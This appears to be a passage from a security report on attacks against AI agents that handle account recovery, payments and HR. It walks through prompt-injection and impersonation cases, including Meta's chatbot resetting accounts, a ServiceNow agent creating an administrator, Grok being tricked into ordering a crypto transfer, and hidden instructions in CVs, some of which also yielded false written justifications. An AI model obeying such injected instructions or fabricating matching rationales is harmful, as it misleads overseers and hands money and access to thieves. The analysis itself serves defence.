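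Two-factor authentication protected many users. The hackers who published the method said it failed on every account with a second factor. According to Krebs on Security, even codes sent by text message, the weakest kind Instagram offers, would probably have blocked it. The recovery tool could replace a password but not the second factor, so a new password alone was not enough to take over a protected account. If Meta had let the same tool remove a lost second factor, a similar bug could have exposed those accounts too.

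### A tricked chatbot or a missing check?

Most press accounts describe Meta's chatbot as easy to trick. The first report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, describes a video in which a hacker asks the chatbot to link a new email address to someone else's account. The chatbot sends a code to the new address, the hacker types it in, and the chatbot offers a password reset. The code proved only that the hacker could read mail sent to the new address. Experts who spoke to Reuters for *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) called this prompt injection.

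Meta disagrees. It wrote in its letter that the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended", and it blamed the missing address check on "a separate code path", meaning software outside the AI tool.

These explanations lead to different defences. If the chatbot was at fault, Meta should train it to recognise impostors, filter suspicious requests and test it against people who lie well. Such measures would lower p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not to zero. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) goes further and concludes that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for account recovery. He expects that Meta has blocked this particular trick, but that there are many others, which nobody can block as a class.

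If the other software was at fault, a model that was harder to fool might have made no difference. The remedy is for ordinary code to check that the address matches the one on file before it sends anything. Even an attacker who completely fooled the chatbot could then only get a reset link sent to the real owner. Meta says it will add this check before it relaunches the tool.

Meta has an obvious interest in clearing its AI, but it made its statement in a formal notice to state officials, and the published method fits that statement, since the hacker in the video did not need a clever argument or a hidden instruction. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection and blames Meta for connecting a support bot to a process that allowed a takeover in one step. Sending the same request through the recovery system without the chatbot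 could settle whether the chatbot was at fault. If the link still went to the wrong address, the takeover did not depend on the chatbot's judgement.

Meta's explanation doesn't make the design look much better, though, because a tool that "functioned as intended" still passed a stranger's email address to a powerful function and relied on another component to refuse it. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". This is a confused deputy in both the narrow and the broad sense, because the system had a right to the account that the requester lacked.

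A strict address check would also turn away people who need help because they have lost the mailbox on file. For these users, Meta would need evidence that is harder to fake than location. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports that the attackers used a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the account's owner. A delay could help more, because most real owners would have time to object if Meta alerted the old address and every logged-in device, then waited several days before changing anything.

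### Making an administrator at ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run IT support and other internal services. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found a way for an outsider with no login to become an administrator in a customer's system. AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* describes three weaknesses, none of which would have been enough for the attack alone.

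The first was a shared secret. ServiceNow's chatbot accepts messages from outside programs, such as a workplace chat service, if they present a secret to prove they are genuine. ServiceNow had supplied the same secret to every customer for its new AI agent connections, so anyone who learned it could send messages to the chatbot of any organisation where those connections were active.

The second weakness was that these connections matched each outside user to an employee's account by email address alone, without asking for a second factor. The chatbot needs this match to apply the right permissions. An attacker who knew an administrator's address, which is often easy to guess, could therefore act as that administrator in the conversation.

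AppOmni described the overall risk from these two weaknesses by themselves as "relatively minimal". It says an attacker could have messaged a human support worker in an executive's name, perhaps to request an account for a fake contractor, but could not have seen the reply.

The third weakness was a very powerful example agent that ServiceNow shipped with its AI product. It could create records in any table of the customer's database, including the tables that store user accounts and role assignments. Costello, posing as an administrator, had the agent create a new user and give that user the administrator role. He then used the ordinary "forgot password" process to get a password for the new account.

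Two safeguards that customers might have relied on did not stop the attack. Companies usually choose which chat channels an agent serves, but Costello found that even an agent with no channel could be reached if it was active and the apparent user had permission. The agent also asked for confirmation before creating each record, but the request went to the attacker's own conversation, where Costello confirmed it. Approval protects a company only if it comes from someone the attacker isn't impersonating, through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

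AppOmni also argues that requiring single sign-on for every login would not have been enough, because the attacker could have told the agent to change the login settings. The company sells security software for ServiceNow, and its description of the flaw as the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far is partly marketing. But its technical account is detailed, and within a week of AppOmni reporting the flaw on 23 October 2025, ServiceNow had replaced the shared secret, removed the agent and updated most of the systems it hosts. Customers who run the software on their own machines had to install the update themselves.

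The flaw was made public in January 2026 and catalogued as CVE-2025-12420. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and includes an assessment by CISA, the US cyber security agency, that lists no exploitation. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow had no evidence of an attack before the fix. This makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule one out, because the system would have treated the intruder's requests as those of a real employee.

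Removing one agent does not stop customers from building others like it. AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor whenever a chatbot links an outside user to an account, reviewing agents before they go live and switching off unused ones. CyberScoop describes related AppOmni research in which a user with few permissions hid instructions in a data field. When a more privileged employee's agent read the field, it recruited a more powerful agent to carry out the instructions. ServiceNow had, by default, grouped agents into teams whose members could find one another. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection turned on. An attacker may therefore be able to assign roles through an agent that lacks that ability, by having it recruit another agent.

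### Attackers wanted this position before AI filled it

Criminals were attacking human help desks well before companies gave the work to AI. In August 2023 Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, warned that callers were persuading service-desk staff at several of its American customers to reset all the second login factors on highly privileged accounts. The callers had chosen the accounts with the most power over other accounts. Their choice supports the prediction that some attackers aim for the most powerful positions, which is hard to test using only attacks on AI.

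Clorox, which makes cleaning products, suffered an attack in the same month. In a lawsuit filed in 2025, it alleges that a caller asked its outsourced help desk for an employee's password and that staff gave it out without checking who was calling. According to the complaint, the caller also had that employee's second authentication factor reset, then used the same method to get into the account of a second employee, who worked in IT security. Clorox is seeking $380 million from the contractor, Cognizant, which denies responsibility and says Clorox hired it only for a narrow set of help-desk services.

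Other victims reported losses on a similar scale. The casino company MGM Resorts estimated that an attack in September 2023 cost it about $100 million. That attack reportedly began with a call to its help desk. Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, expected an attack in April 2025 to reduce its profit by about £300 million. Its chairman told a parliamentary committee that the intruders had got in by impersonating someone and that a third party was involved. The attackers probably earned far less than their victims lost, but an impostor who gets one employee's login can cause damage on this scale.

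The Clorox complaint and the Instagram case describe nearly the same failure. In each, someone asked for access to another person's account and received it because no person or software checked who was asking. If a company replaces its help-desk staff with an AI agent but keeps the same weak procedure, attackers still have a reason to call.

### Is an AI help desk easier to fool than a person?

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to trickery. Researchers could test this fairly by sending the same impostors with the same stories to human and AI help desks, and counting how many genuine users each desk turned away. The known cases aren't enough for this comparison because they include only the desks that failed.

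An AI help desk should be harder to fool than a human one. A tired clerk may skip a check for a caller who sounds like an angry executive, or may take a bribe. Software can block every reset until the second factor or the address on file matches, whatever the caller says. It can also record every conversation in full and compare thousands of them. Meta said in March 2026 that its AI had caught an account takeover in early tests by combining a new location, a changed password and profile edits, each of which would have looked harmless to a human reviewer. Yet the Instagram campaign lasted 45 days despite such systems, perhaps partly because the attackers disguised their location.

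Most of these advantages come from the ordinary software around the model. When the model itself decides whether a story is convincing, it has no clear advantage over a clerk, and its mistakes are easier to repeat. A trick that fools an AI help desk will often work again in the next chat, at any hour, until someone changes the system. The same trick may fail with a different clerk, and clerks who keep hearing the same odd story may mention it to each other. Android Authority similarly compares one support worker's error with the same error repeated around the clock.

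The effort each attempt takes matters as much as its chance of success. Suppose, using invented figures, that an impostor fools a human clerk 20% of the time and an AI help desk 2% of the time. If each phone call takes half an hour including research, the impostor can make ten calls in five hours and expect to take over two accounts. If a script can start 1,000 chats in the same five hours, the impostor can expect to take over 20. An AI help desk that is ten times harder to fool could therefore still lose ten times as many accounts. In Herley's terms, moving from phone calls to automated chats can make the attack scalable. Limits on repeated requests would help, although an attacker who tries each account only once is harder to spot.

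The comparison between an AI help desk and a clerk changes when the attacker wants one particular administrator's account. The number of chats matters less, because the company can lock that account after a few failed requests. An AI help desk with a low p and compulsory checks would then probably be safer than a clerk. Since mass attacks on ordinary users and targeted attacks on administrators may favour different designs, companies could keep the AI for ordinary users and give administrators a separate recovery process that the AI cannot start.

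Automation also has some benefits that people locked out of their accounts would lose if every request had to wait for a human. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security says that recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system. Meta reported in December 2025 that its success rate in recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the United States and Canada that year. Sending only the difficult cases to a person is a sensible compromise, but an impostor can make a case look difficult, and the clerk who receives it then faces the same kind of caller that Clorox describes. That clerk needs a check they can't waive, such as calling the account's owner back on a number already on file.

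## What can an attacker gain from an AI system that moves money?

An attacker who takes over an AI system that moves money can steal directly, while one who takes over an identity system still has to turn that access into something of value. Attackers also have more of these money-moving systems to choose from as developers publish more payment tools. The gain depends on which part of the payment process the agent handles and whether the victim can get the money back.

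### From a new supplier to the bank statement

Paying a supplier usually involves five steps: recording the supplier's bank details, checking each invoice against an order, approving the payment, releasing the money, and later comparing the bank statement with the accounts (reconciliation). A company can give any of these steps to an AI agent, or all of them to the same agent.

| Stage | What the agent does | What an attacker could do with it |
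|---|---|---|
| Supplier set-up | Creates supplier records and updates bank details | Add a fake supplier, or redirect a real supplier's money |
| Invoice matching | Compares invoices with orders and deliveries | Get a false or inflated invoice accepted |
| Approval | Authorises payments, perhaps up to a limit | Get a false invoice authorised |
| Release | Instructs the bank to pay | Send money immediately |
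| Reconciliation | Compares bank statements with the accounts | Hide a theft that has already happened |

Only the release stage moves money, so an attacker who controls an earlier stage needs the later ones to let the payment through. If the wholesaler's agent accepts a fake €4,200 invoice but a manager approves every payment, the attacker also has to get past the manager. A reconciliation agent can't pay anyone, but if it marks a stolen payment as correct, the thief has time to move the money. An agent that only matches invoices might interest a spy, because invoices show what a company buys and at what price.

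### Why bank details can be worth more than a payment

Suppose the wholesaler pays its packaging supplier €4,200 every week. An attacker who hijacks the release agent can steal the same amount by sending one extra payment. No invoice supports that payment, so reconciliation should expose it unless that process has also been compromised.

If the attacker instead changes the supplier's bank details, they get every payment until somebody notices. If the supplier complains after four missed payments, the attacker has taken €16,800. Doing the same to 20 suppliers of this size would bring in €336,000. The wholesaler would usually still owe its suppliers the money, so it would pay twice.

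This fraud is also harder to spot. The packaging has arrived, the invoice is real and the amount matches the order, so a careful manager would approve the payment. The bank statement then shows the expected amount. Every later check can work properly and the money can still go to the thief, because each check relies on the supplier record.

An agent that can edit suppliers' bank details controls who receives money without needing access to it, much as an agent that can reset passwords controls who gets into an account. A company that ranked its agents by how much each one can pay would put the supplier set-up agent last and underrate this risk.

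A thief might still prefer a release agent that can send €500,000 in a single payment, especially if the company phones suppliers to confirm new bank details. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, a guidance sheet on recovering stolen transfers, recommends verifying every payment change with the intended recipient. An agent could start this check, but it would have to use contact details already on file, because the phone number in an email announcing new bank details may belong to the thief.

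### The procurement agent that other agents trust

The May 2026 guidance from six national cyber agencies, led by the Australian Signals Directorate, includes a hypothetical scenario that combines several stages of this process.

In the scenario, an attacker compromises a minor tool and uses it to gain a procurement agent's broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Other agents already rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments without triggering alerts. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted agent's account, which delays detection.

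The ability to change contracts may be the most useful part of this access. If the company checks invoices against the contract price, an attacker can raise that price to make an inflated invoice match. Email access could also help, because the attacker could use the company's own mailbox to answer questions from a supplier or manager.

If a payment agent trusts the procurement agent and releases whatever payments it has approved, the two agents together provide only one check. The agencies recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and human approval as well when the stakes are high. Using several agents protects the company only if they consult different records. Agents that read the same altered contract will probably all approve the same payment, and attacks that fool one model often fool others.

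In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a scheduling component used by a customer support agent, which keeps relying on old permission checks instead of making a new one for each request. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A refund agent also sends money out, often to people the company has never met, though companies may not think of it as a payment agent.

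### Two thefts from AI-controlled wallets

The clearest real thefts from AI systems with spending power involve cryptocurrency wallets, which hold or control the secret keys that authorise transfers. In March 2025, AIXBT, an AI agent that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets, sent an attacker about 55 ether, then worth roughly $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the money came from a "simulation wallet", which held real ether and was used to build model portfolios.

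AIXBT's operator, known as 0rxbt, called the theft a "dashboard access hack" and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent, but the agent sent the money after receiving two malicious prompts. The OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) mentions both the dashboard and the prompts, so the attacker probably broke into the dashboard and used it to give the agent instructions. If so, training the model to distrust strangers would have done little to prevent the theft, because the instructions came through its operator's own channel. The team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its keys.

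The second theft, in May 2026, involved two AI systems, Grok and Bankr. Grok is a chatbot from the AI developer xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. Bankr's bot carries out cryptocurrency transfers requested in ordinary language, including in posts on X. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with it, and had created one for Grok. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the money.

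CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from posts on X, although the original prompt had been deleted. The attacker posted a message in Morse code. Grok translated it into a plain instruction to send tokens and tagged Bankr's bot in its public reply. The bot treated the reply as a command and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr confirmed that a prompt injection made Grok issue the transfer instruction.

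Grok could trigger payments without a payment tool of its own, because Bankr's bot carried out instructions in Grok's replies. Parisel's graph of influence would show this connection as an arrow from Grok to Bankr's bot. Bankr had once blocked the connection by making its bot ignore Grok's replies, but left the block out when it rewrote the software.

The wallet also needed a membership token to make full use of Bankr's transfer features. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker supplied it as a gift, whereas CryptoSlate says only that the attacker found it in the wallet. If it was a gift, the attacker expanded the agent's permissions from outside before using them, and a review of the permissions xAI or Bankr had deliberately granted would have missed this.

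The attacker returned about 80% of the money. A group representing holders of the token says the attacker offered to do so only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details. BeInCrypto valued the full amount at about $174,000, so the remaining 20% was worth roughly $35,000.

Both agents posted in public and had their own wallets, so these thefts are limited evidence about agents that pay a company's invoices. The two agents may also have been unusually easy for thieves to find. On most blockchains, anyone who knows a wallet's address can look up its balance. For thieves, this partly solves the problem Herley described of telling valuable targets from worthless ones. A thief usually can't look up how much a company's invoice agent is allowed to spend.

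### Tests of agents that can spend

Zscaler tested the payment scam it had found on the web, a page posing as documentation for programming software. Hidden text on the page told AI agents that they needed a $3 developer licence to fix an error, and the page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency. Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool, set no spending limit and ran it in a sealed test environment with 26 models. Four of them paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

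A different scam might have fooled a different set of models, so four out of 26 is not a general success rate. The small price is more worrying, because many companies would let an agent spend $3 on software without asking anyone. A scammer whose page drew payments from 10,000 agents would collect $30,000. The page's cryptocurrency address had received payments, but they were for more than $3, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks.

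An attacker can also hide the instruction in the description of a service. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) describes an agent that searches a marketplace for a payment processor while booking a business trip. One listing includes a "compliance note" requiring all payments to go through a particular address, which belongs to the attacker. Several widely used commercial models followed the note and redirected the money, while Claude 3 Haiku, a small and fairly old model, refused. The payment had valid signatures and left a normal-looking record. This was one of 33 structural weaknesses the researchers documented on three commercial platforms.

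In other cases the attacker is a real seller who wants to win business dishonestly. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents order food from restaurants' agents. It tests whether a restaurant can win orders through psychological persuasion, fake credentials or prompt injection, and whether stronger competition changes the result. This fraud is hard to block by checking the account number, because the money goes to the seller the agent chose.

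*Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) uses real money to test how well agents buy data. Each of 12 model configurations attempted 80 payment tasks, 26 of them adversarial. The agents paid in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar, and the simulated sellers shared one receiving wallet. Each agent had a budget, chose its own sellers and decided which checks to make. Before paying, it could compare a quote with the listed price, see whether the quote had expired and look through its past purchases. Afterward, it could check what it received against what it had ordered. The researchers graded the answer, the transactions and the expense report. Grading only the answer would miss an agent that found the right data after paying a dishonest seller.

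### Can the victim get the money back?

Thieves often defeat payment processes run by people. In business email fraud, for example, criminals impersonate a supplier, manager or lawyer to obtain a payment. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims filed 24,768 complaints about this fraud in 2025 and reported losses of $3.05 billion, up from $2.77 billion in 2024. The average loss was about $123,000 per complaint, similar to the losses in the two wallet thefts.

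These figures show that many thieves already know how to write convincing payment requests and receive the proceeds. If a company gives a clerk's job to an agent, the same thieves can send it the same emails, perhaps with hidden instructions added. The figures don't show whether an agent would be fooled less often than a clerk, because nobody knows how many fraudulent emails clerks rejected.

How much a thief keeps depends heavily on the payment method.

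| Method | How the victim can recover the money | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Dispute the charge with the card issuer, which may reverse it | Deadlines, and proof that the charge was wrong |
| Bank transfer | Ask the banks to recall the payment or freeze the receiving account | The thief may already have moved the money |
| Cryptocurrency | Find the thief, or get help from the police or companies handling the money | No bank can cancel the transfer |

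Stolen money is generally easiest to recover when it was paid by card. The FBI recorded $283 million in losses from card and cheque fraud, which the law firm Adams and Reese calls modest compared with losses by wire transfer and cryptocurrency. The FBI figure probably understates card losses, since many cardholders report fraud only to their bank. AI agents may make card payments harder to dispute, because a company that authorised an agent to use its card could struggle to show that it did not authorise a particular purchase.

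Bank transfers made up 86% of the payments reported in business email fraud. An FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen money handled 3,900 cases in 2025, covering many kinds of fraud. Banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves had tried to take in those cases, or 58%. The rate was 61% for domestic transfers and, by subtraction, about 52% for international ones.

These rates apply only to cases the team took on, and a freeze does not guarantee that the victim gets the money back. Even if all the frozen money had come from business email fraud, it would equal only 22% of the year's reported losses from that fraud. Most victims should therefore expect worse odds than 58%, although some banks recover money without the FBI's help.

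Two linked cases show how much the outcome of a theft can depend on timing. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to an account chosen by thieves after receiving an email that appeared to come from a title company. The FBI had the account frozen and learned that its owner was also a fraud victim, whom the thieves had told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. In April, the thieves got a city government in Oregon to send over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank questioned the transfer because of the earlier freeze, and the sending bank recalled it.

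Cryptocurrency has no equivalent of this recall. CryptoSlate notes that recovery depends on the other parties, public pressure or the police. The return of most of Grok's money is therefore a poor guide to what other victims should expect. An agent that pays in cryptocurrency needs nearly all of its protection before the transfer.

### What spending caps leave open

A spending cap limits the direct gain from a hijack. CryptoSlate argues that a daily or per-payment limit could have reduced or blocked the Grok theft, depending on how high Bankr set it. The limit has to be enforced by ordinary software outside the model, so that a hijacked agent can't override it.

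A cap on each payment is weak by itself. An agent limited to €5,000 per payment that can make 20 payments a day could still lose €100,000 before anyone arrives the next morning. A cap on the daily total would limit that loss, but it has to be high enough for the busiest day of the month, and a patient attacker can stay below it. Caps also do little against the $3 scam or a diverted supplier payment, because both amounts look normal.

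In those cases, who gets paid matters more. A list of approved recipients would have stopped the Grok transfer, as long as the attacker's address was not on it. But somebody has to add new suppliers and update old ones. The list offers almost no protection if the paying agent can edit it, and if another agent edits it, that agent becomes the better target.

### What signed mandates leave open

A signed mandate is a digital record of what a user has authorised, with a signature that reveals later changes. Google published the best-known system of this kind, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in 2025. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, explains that the protocol's first version focused on purchases in which the user stays present and approves each final mandate through a trusted interface.

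*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) built this process with four agents in order to attack it. A shopping agent takes the user's request, and a merchant's agent supplies products and prices. A third agent manages the user's credentials and provides the payment data, and the merchant's payment processor's agent verifies and processes the payment. If a thief changes the amount after the user signs, the signature should no longer match.

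The signature does not protect anything that happened before it. A product description with hidden instructions could make the shopping agent recommend a dishonest seller, and the user might then sign a valid mandate to pay that seller. *Beyond the Mandate* lists product catalogues, tool results and messages between agents among the inputs that signed mandates leave unprotected. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) is about the same problem.

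A careful user may spot a strange seller or price on the final screen. This check is weaker if the user signed general limits in advance and left the agent to shop alone. At the wholesaler, a mandate could prove that a manager approved €4,200 for a particular account, but not that the account belonged to the packaging supplier.

Mandates still make it harder to alter a payment on its way to the bank, and they give investigators a reliable record of what the user approved. But companies that adopt AP2 may not be equally safe, because the protocol lets each one decide how to connect its agents to tools and whether those agents share tools.

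### What delayed release leaves open

A company can also hold payments for a day or two before releasing them, because preventing a bad transfer is much easier than recovering one, especially in cryptocurrency. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval before high-impact actions and says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when to require it.

A delay helps only if someone who could recognise the fraud hears about the payment in time. If thieves have changed the packaging supplier's bank details, a two-day hold on the next payment will probably achieve nothing, because the invoice is real and the amount is right. The company would do better to hold the first payment to any new account and to notify the supplier, through its old contact details, as soon as its bank details change. If the agent can also edit the contact details, the warning could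 go to the thieves.

Delaying payments can also hold up deliveries, because a supplier may refuse to ship until the money arrives. Companies therefore usually need some way to release urgent payments early. This is why thieves who impersonate suppliers and executives often claim to be in a hurry. If the agent can waive the delay when an email sounds urgent enough, an attacker can avoid the delay by making the email sound more urgent.

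## What can an attacker gain from an AI system in HR?

An attacker who hijacks an HR agent could be after pay, system access or personal data, and each requires the agent to have different permissions. A personnel record, like a supplier record, contains bank details that determine where money goes. In many companies, the personnel record also determines who gets a login. HR systems also hold salaries, health information and copies of passports.

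### Diverting salaries

Criminals already divert salaries without hijacking any AI. In October 2025 Microsoft described a group it calls Storm-2657, which attacked staff at US universities that used Workday, an online HR service. The group sent emails about an outbreak of illness on campus or a misconduct report, with links to fake login pages that captured passwords and one-time codes. The attackers then opened the victim's mailbox and created a rule that deleted messages from Workday, including its usual warning about changed bank details. With the rule in place, they entered Workday through single sign-on and replaced the victim's bank details.

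Microsoft found 11 compromised accounts at three universities, which the group used to send phishing emails to nearly 6,000 addresses at 25 universities. The victims had either no second login factor or one that a fake page could capture, and the attack did not rely on a flaw in Workday. A second group has diverted salaries in Canada, according to Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755*.

Storm-2657 had to trick each victim separately, whereas an agent that edits bank details may have access to everyone's. As an invented example, if employees each take home €2,500 a month, an attacker who hijacks the company's HR agent the day before payroll runs and redirects 40 salaries would collect €100,000. The fraud would probably last only one payday, because people quickly notice a missing salary. The attacker would also need many bank accounts, since software can easily spot 40 salaries going to the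 same one.

Storm-2657 had access to employees' mailboxes, but an attacker who hijacks the HR agent normally would not. The warning would therefore reach employees, unless the agent can also change their email addresses.

On the other hand, theft through a hijacked agent might be harder to spot in the logs. Microsoft says investigators have to compare email and Workday records to detect these attacks, and gives an example in which the deletion rule and the bank change appeared on the same day. A hijacked agent would leave no such rule, and the bank change would come from an account that makes them routinely.

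An impostor could also change an employee's bank details by writing to the agent in the employee's name, unless the employee has to log in and confirm the change. Microsoft recommends login methods that a fake page can't capture, such as a physical security key.

### Inventing an employee

When a company hires someone, provisioning software can read the new personnel record and set up the person's accounts. This saves IT staff from creating each account by hand, but it also lets anyone who can add a record indirectly create a login. The table follows an invented finance analyst from the record to a working account.

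| Step | What happens | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel record | The hijacked agent adds the analyst, with a personal email address that the attacker controls | Software rejects any new record without a vacancy and a contract that a person has approved |
| Account | Provisioning software finds the record and creates a company account | The analyst's supposed manager has to confirm the hire first |
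| Roles | A rule gives the account the access that finance analysts normally get | New accounts get only email and basic tools until someone approves more |
| First login | The system sends an activation link to the personal address | IT staff check the new employee's identity before handing over the login |
| Second factor | The attacker registers their own phone | The account works only on a laptop that the company has issued |

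The check on the personnel record is the most useful because it also keeps the invented analyst off the payroll. It fails if the same agent can create vacancies and file contracts. The manager's confirmation is a good second check, as long as the request goes to an address the agent can't edit.

An attacker might avoid some of these checks by reactivating a former employee, who already has a contract on file. Changing a current employee's job title could attract even less attention, if the software grants access based on title. A saboteur could instead mark the whole security team as having left, which would lock them out at any company that closes accounts automatically.

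None of the nine hijacks described earlier involved an invented employee. The closest is AppOmni's ServiceNow demonstration, in which the agent created an administrator account without a personnel record. But impostors have obtained logins by getting hired. KnowBe4, a security training company, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a software engineer who was a North Korean using a stolen American identity. The impostor had passed video interviews and a background check. KnowBe4 noticed when malware appeared on the new laptop, and said it had lost no data. An attacker who could add a personnel record through an agent would not need to pass the interviews.

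Storm-2657 also used HR software to keep its access. In some cases the attackers used the victim's Workday profile to register their own phone numbers as the victim's second factor, so they no longer needed the victim to approve a login. An agent that edits contact details in such a system may therefore control part of the login process, even if its owner considers its work clerical.

### The McHire flaw

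Most McDonald's franchisees use the hiring site McHire. Applicants chat with Olivia, a Paradox.ai bot that collects their contact details and the shifts they can work. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found a login page for Paradox.ai staff and entered "123456" as both the username and the password. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, their account of the flaw on ian.sh, describes how this made them administrators of a test restaurant.

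The researchers then applied for a job there and saw that the system had assigned their chat a number around 64,185,742. When they requested lower numbers, the system returned other applicants' names, addresses and phone numbers, along with tokens for logging in as those applicants. They concluded that they could retrieve the personal data of more than 64 million applicants.

Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) reports that they downloaded only seven chat records, five of which contained personal details. It also says that no Social Security numbers were exposed and that most of the accessible records were not tied to a candidate. If so, fewer than about 32 million records contained an applicant's details, which is still a large number. Paradox.ai says its records show that no other outsider used the test account.

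Paradox.ai stressed that the flaw affected only one client. But Krebs on Security found that malware had separately stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer's device that same month, including logins for the accounts of other large clients such as Lockheed Martin and Pepsi. Paradox.ai replied that few of the passwords still worked and that it had required single sign-on with a second factor since 2020. The stolen data also included the developer's single sign-on password and a login cookie set to expire in December 2025.

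Carroll and Curry had tried prompt injection on Olivia first, but the bot seemed limited to preset replies. It was therefore harder to attack than the ordinary website behind it, and a company that tested only the bot would have missed the flaw.

### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems during a test under a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software for tasks such as sales and HR. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral used AI as the tool for its attack, and nobody has reported that it hijacked one of Anthropic's own agents.

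Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems, but said it had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the company's suppliers, so the two sides may be counting the 12 hours from different starting points. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

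Anthropic accuses Cathedral of overstating the risk to national security and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft for the Washington Post. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the Post's story, reports that he considers the problem serious and thinks Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, although he says every company struggles with this risk.

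Neither side disputes that an outsider got into HR systems at a company that works on AI security. Information about salaries and job offers would help a rival recruit Anthropic's staff, and could help a spy decide whom to approach. Personnel files may also contain the birth dates and employee numbers that a help desk asks for, which a thief could use to impersonate an employee more convincingly.

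### Instructions hidden in CVs

A recruiting agent has to read documents from strangers who benefit if it misjudges them. Barach (2026) points out in *ResumeShield* that this reverses the usual relationship between an assessor and the material being assessed. Candidates can hide instructions in white text, zero-size letters or a file's metadata, where the model can read them but the recruiter can't see them.

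Some job applicants hide text in their CVs, but seldom instructions to the AI model. For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, or about 1%, for hidden text. More than 90% of these contained only hidden keywords or experience, such as a list of skills. By their figures, roughly one CV in 1,400 contained a hidden instruction to the model. In the dataset with the longest history, the share of CVs with any hidden text rose from 0.6–0.8% before 2024 to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in late 2025.

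Hidden keywords are hard to detect from the text alone, because a false claim to know Python looks just like a true one. In a test, two general prompt injection detectors found only 5% and 7% of the manipulated CVs. Zhang and colleagues' detector instead looks for text that a person couldn't see, and costs about a hundredth of a cent per CV.

Instructions hidden in a CV work well on an unprotected model. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open-weight models on synthetic CVs. The hidden instructions included claims that a manager had already chosen the candidate and that the company had waived the missing qualifications. Compliance reached about 96% without protection and fell below 6% with the best defences. These included warning the model that the CV was only evidence and replacing the spaces in the CV with a symbol to mark the candidate's text. One model, Nemotron-3-Ultra,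 kept following the instructions despite these defences. The tests did not include attackers who adapt to the defences, and such attackers have easily beaten similar marking elsewhere.

Barach reports a better result. Separating the CV from the operator's instructions stopped every attack, while filtering alone let 16.7% through. But Barach used a simulated screener programmed to follow instructions only outside the section marked as the CV, so the separation was bound to work. Nemotron's behaviour suggests that a real model may still follow instructions inside that section.

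Staff can misuse a screening system too. Roy and colleagues had an unauthorised user ask the models to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. The models complied 65% of the time when the prompt gave only the hiring rule, and about 6% of the time when it also stated who could change the rule. Marking the user's text in addition reduced this to about 1%.

In all 93 cases where an attack reversed a decision, the written justification was also wrong. In one example, the model changed its finding on a required qualification from "not met" to "met" and supplied an explanation to match. A manager who reviewed only the model's reasons could approve the candidate without noticing the error, so reviewers need to see the CV.

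### How high should HR rank?

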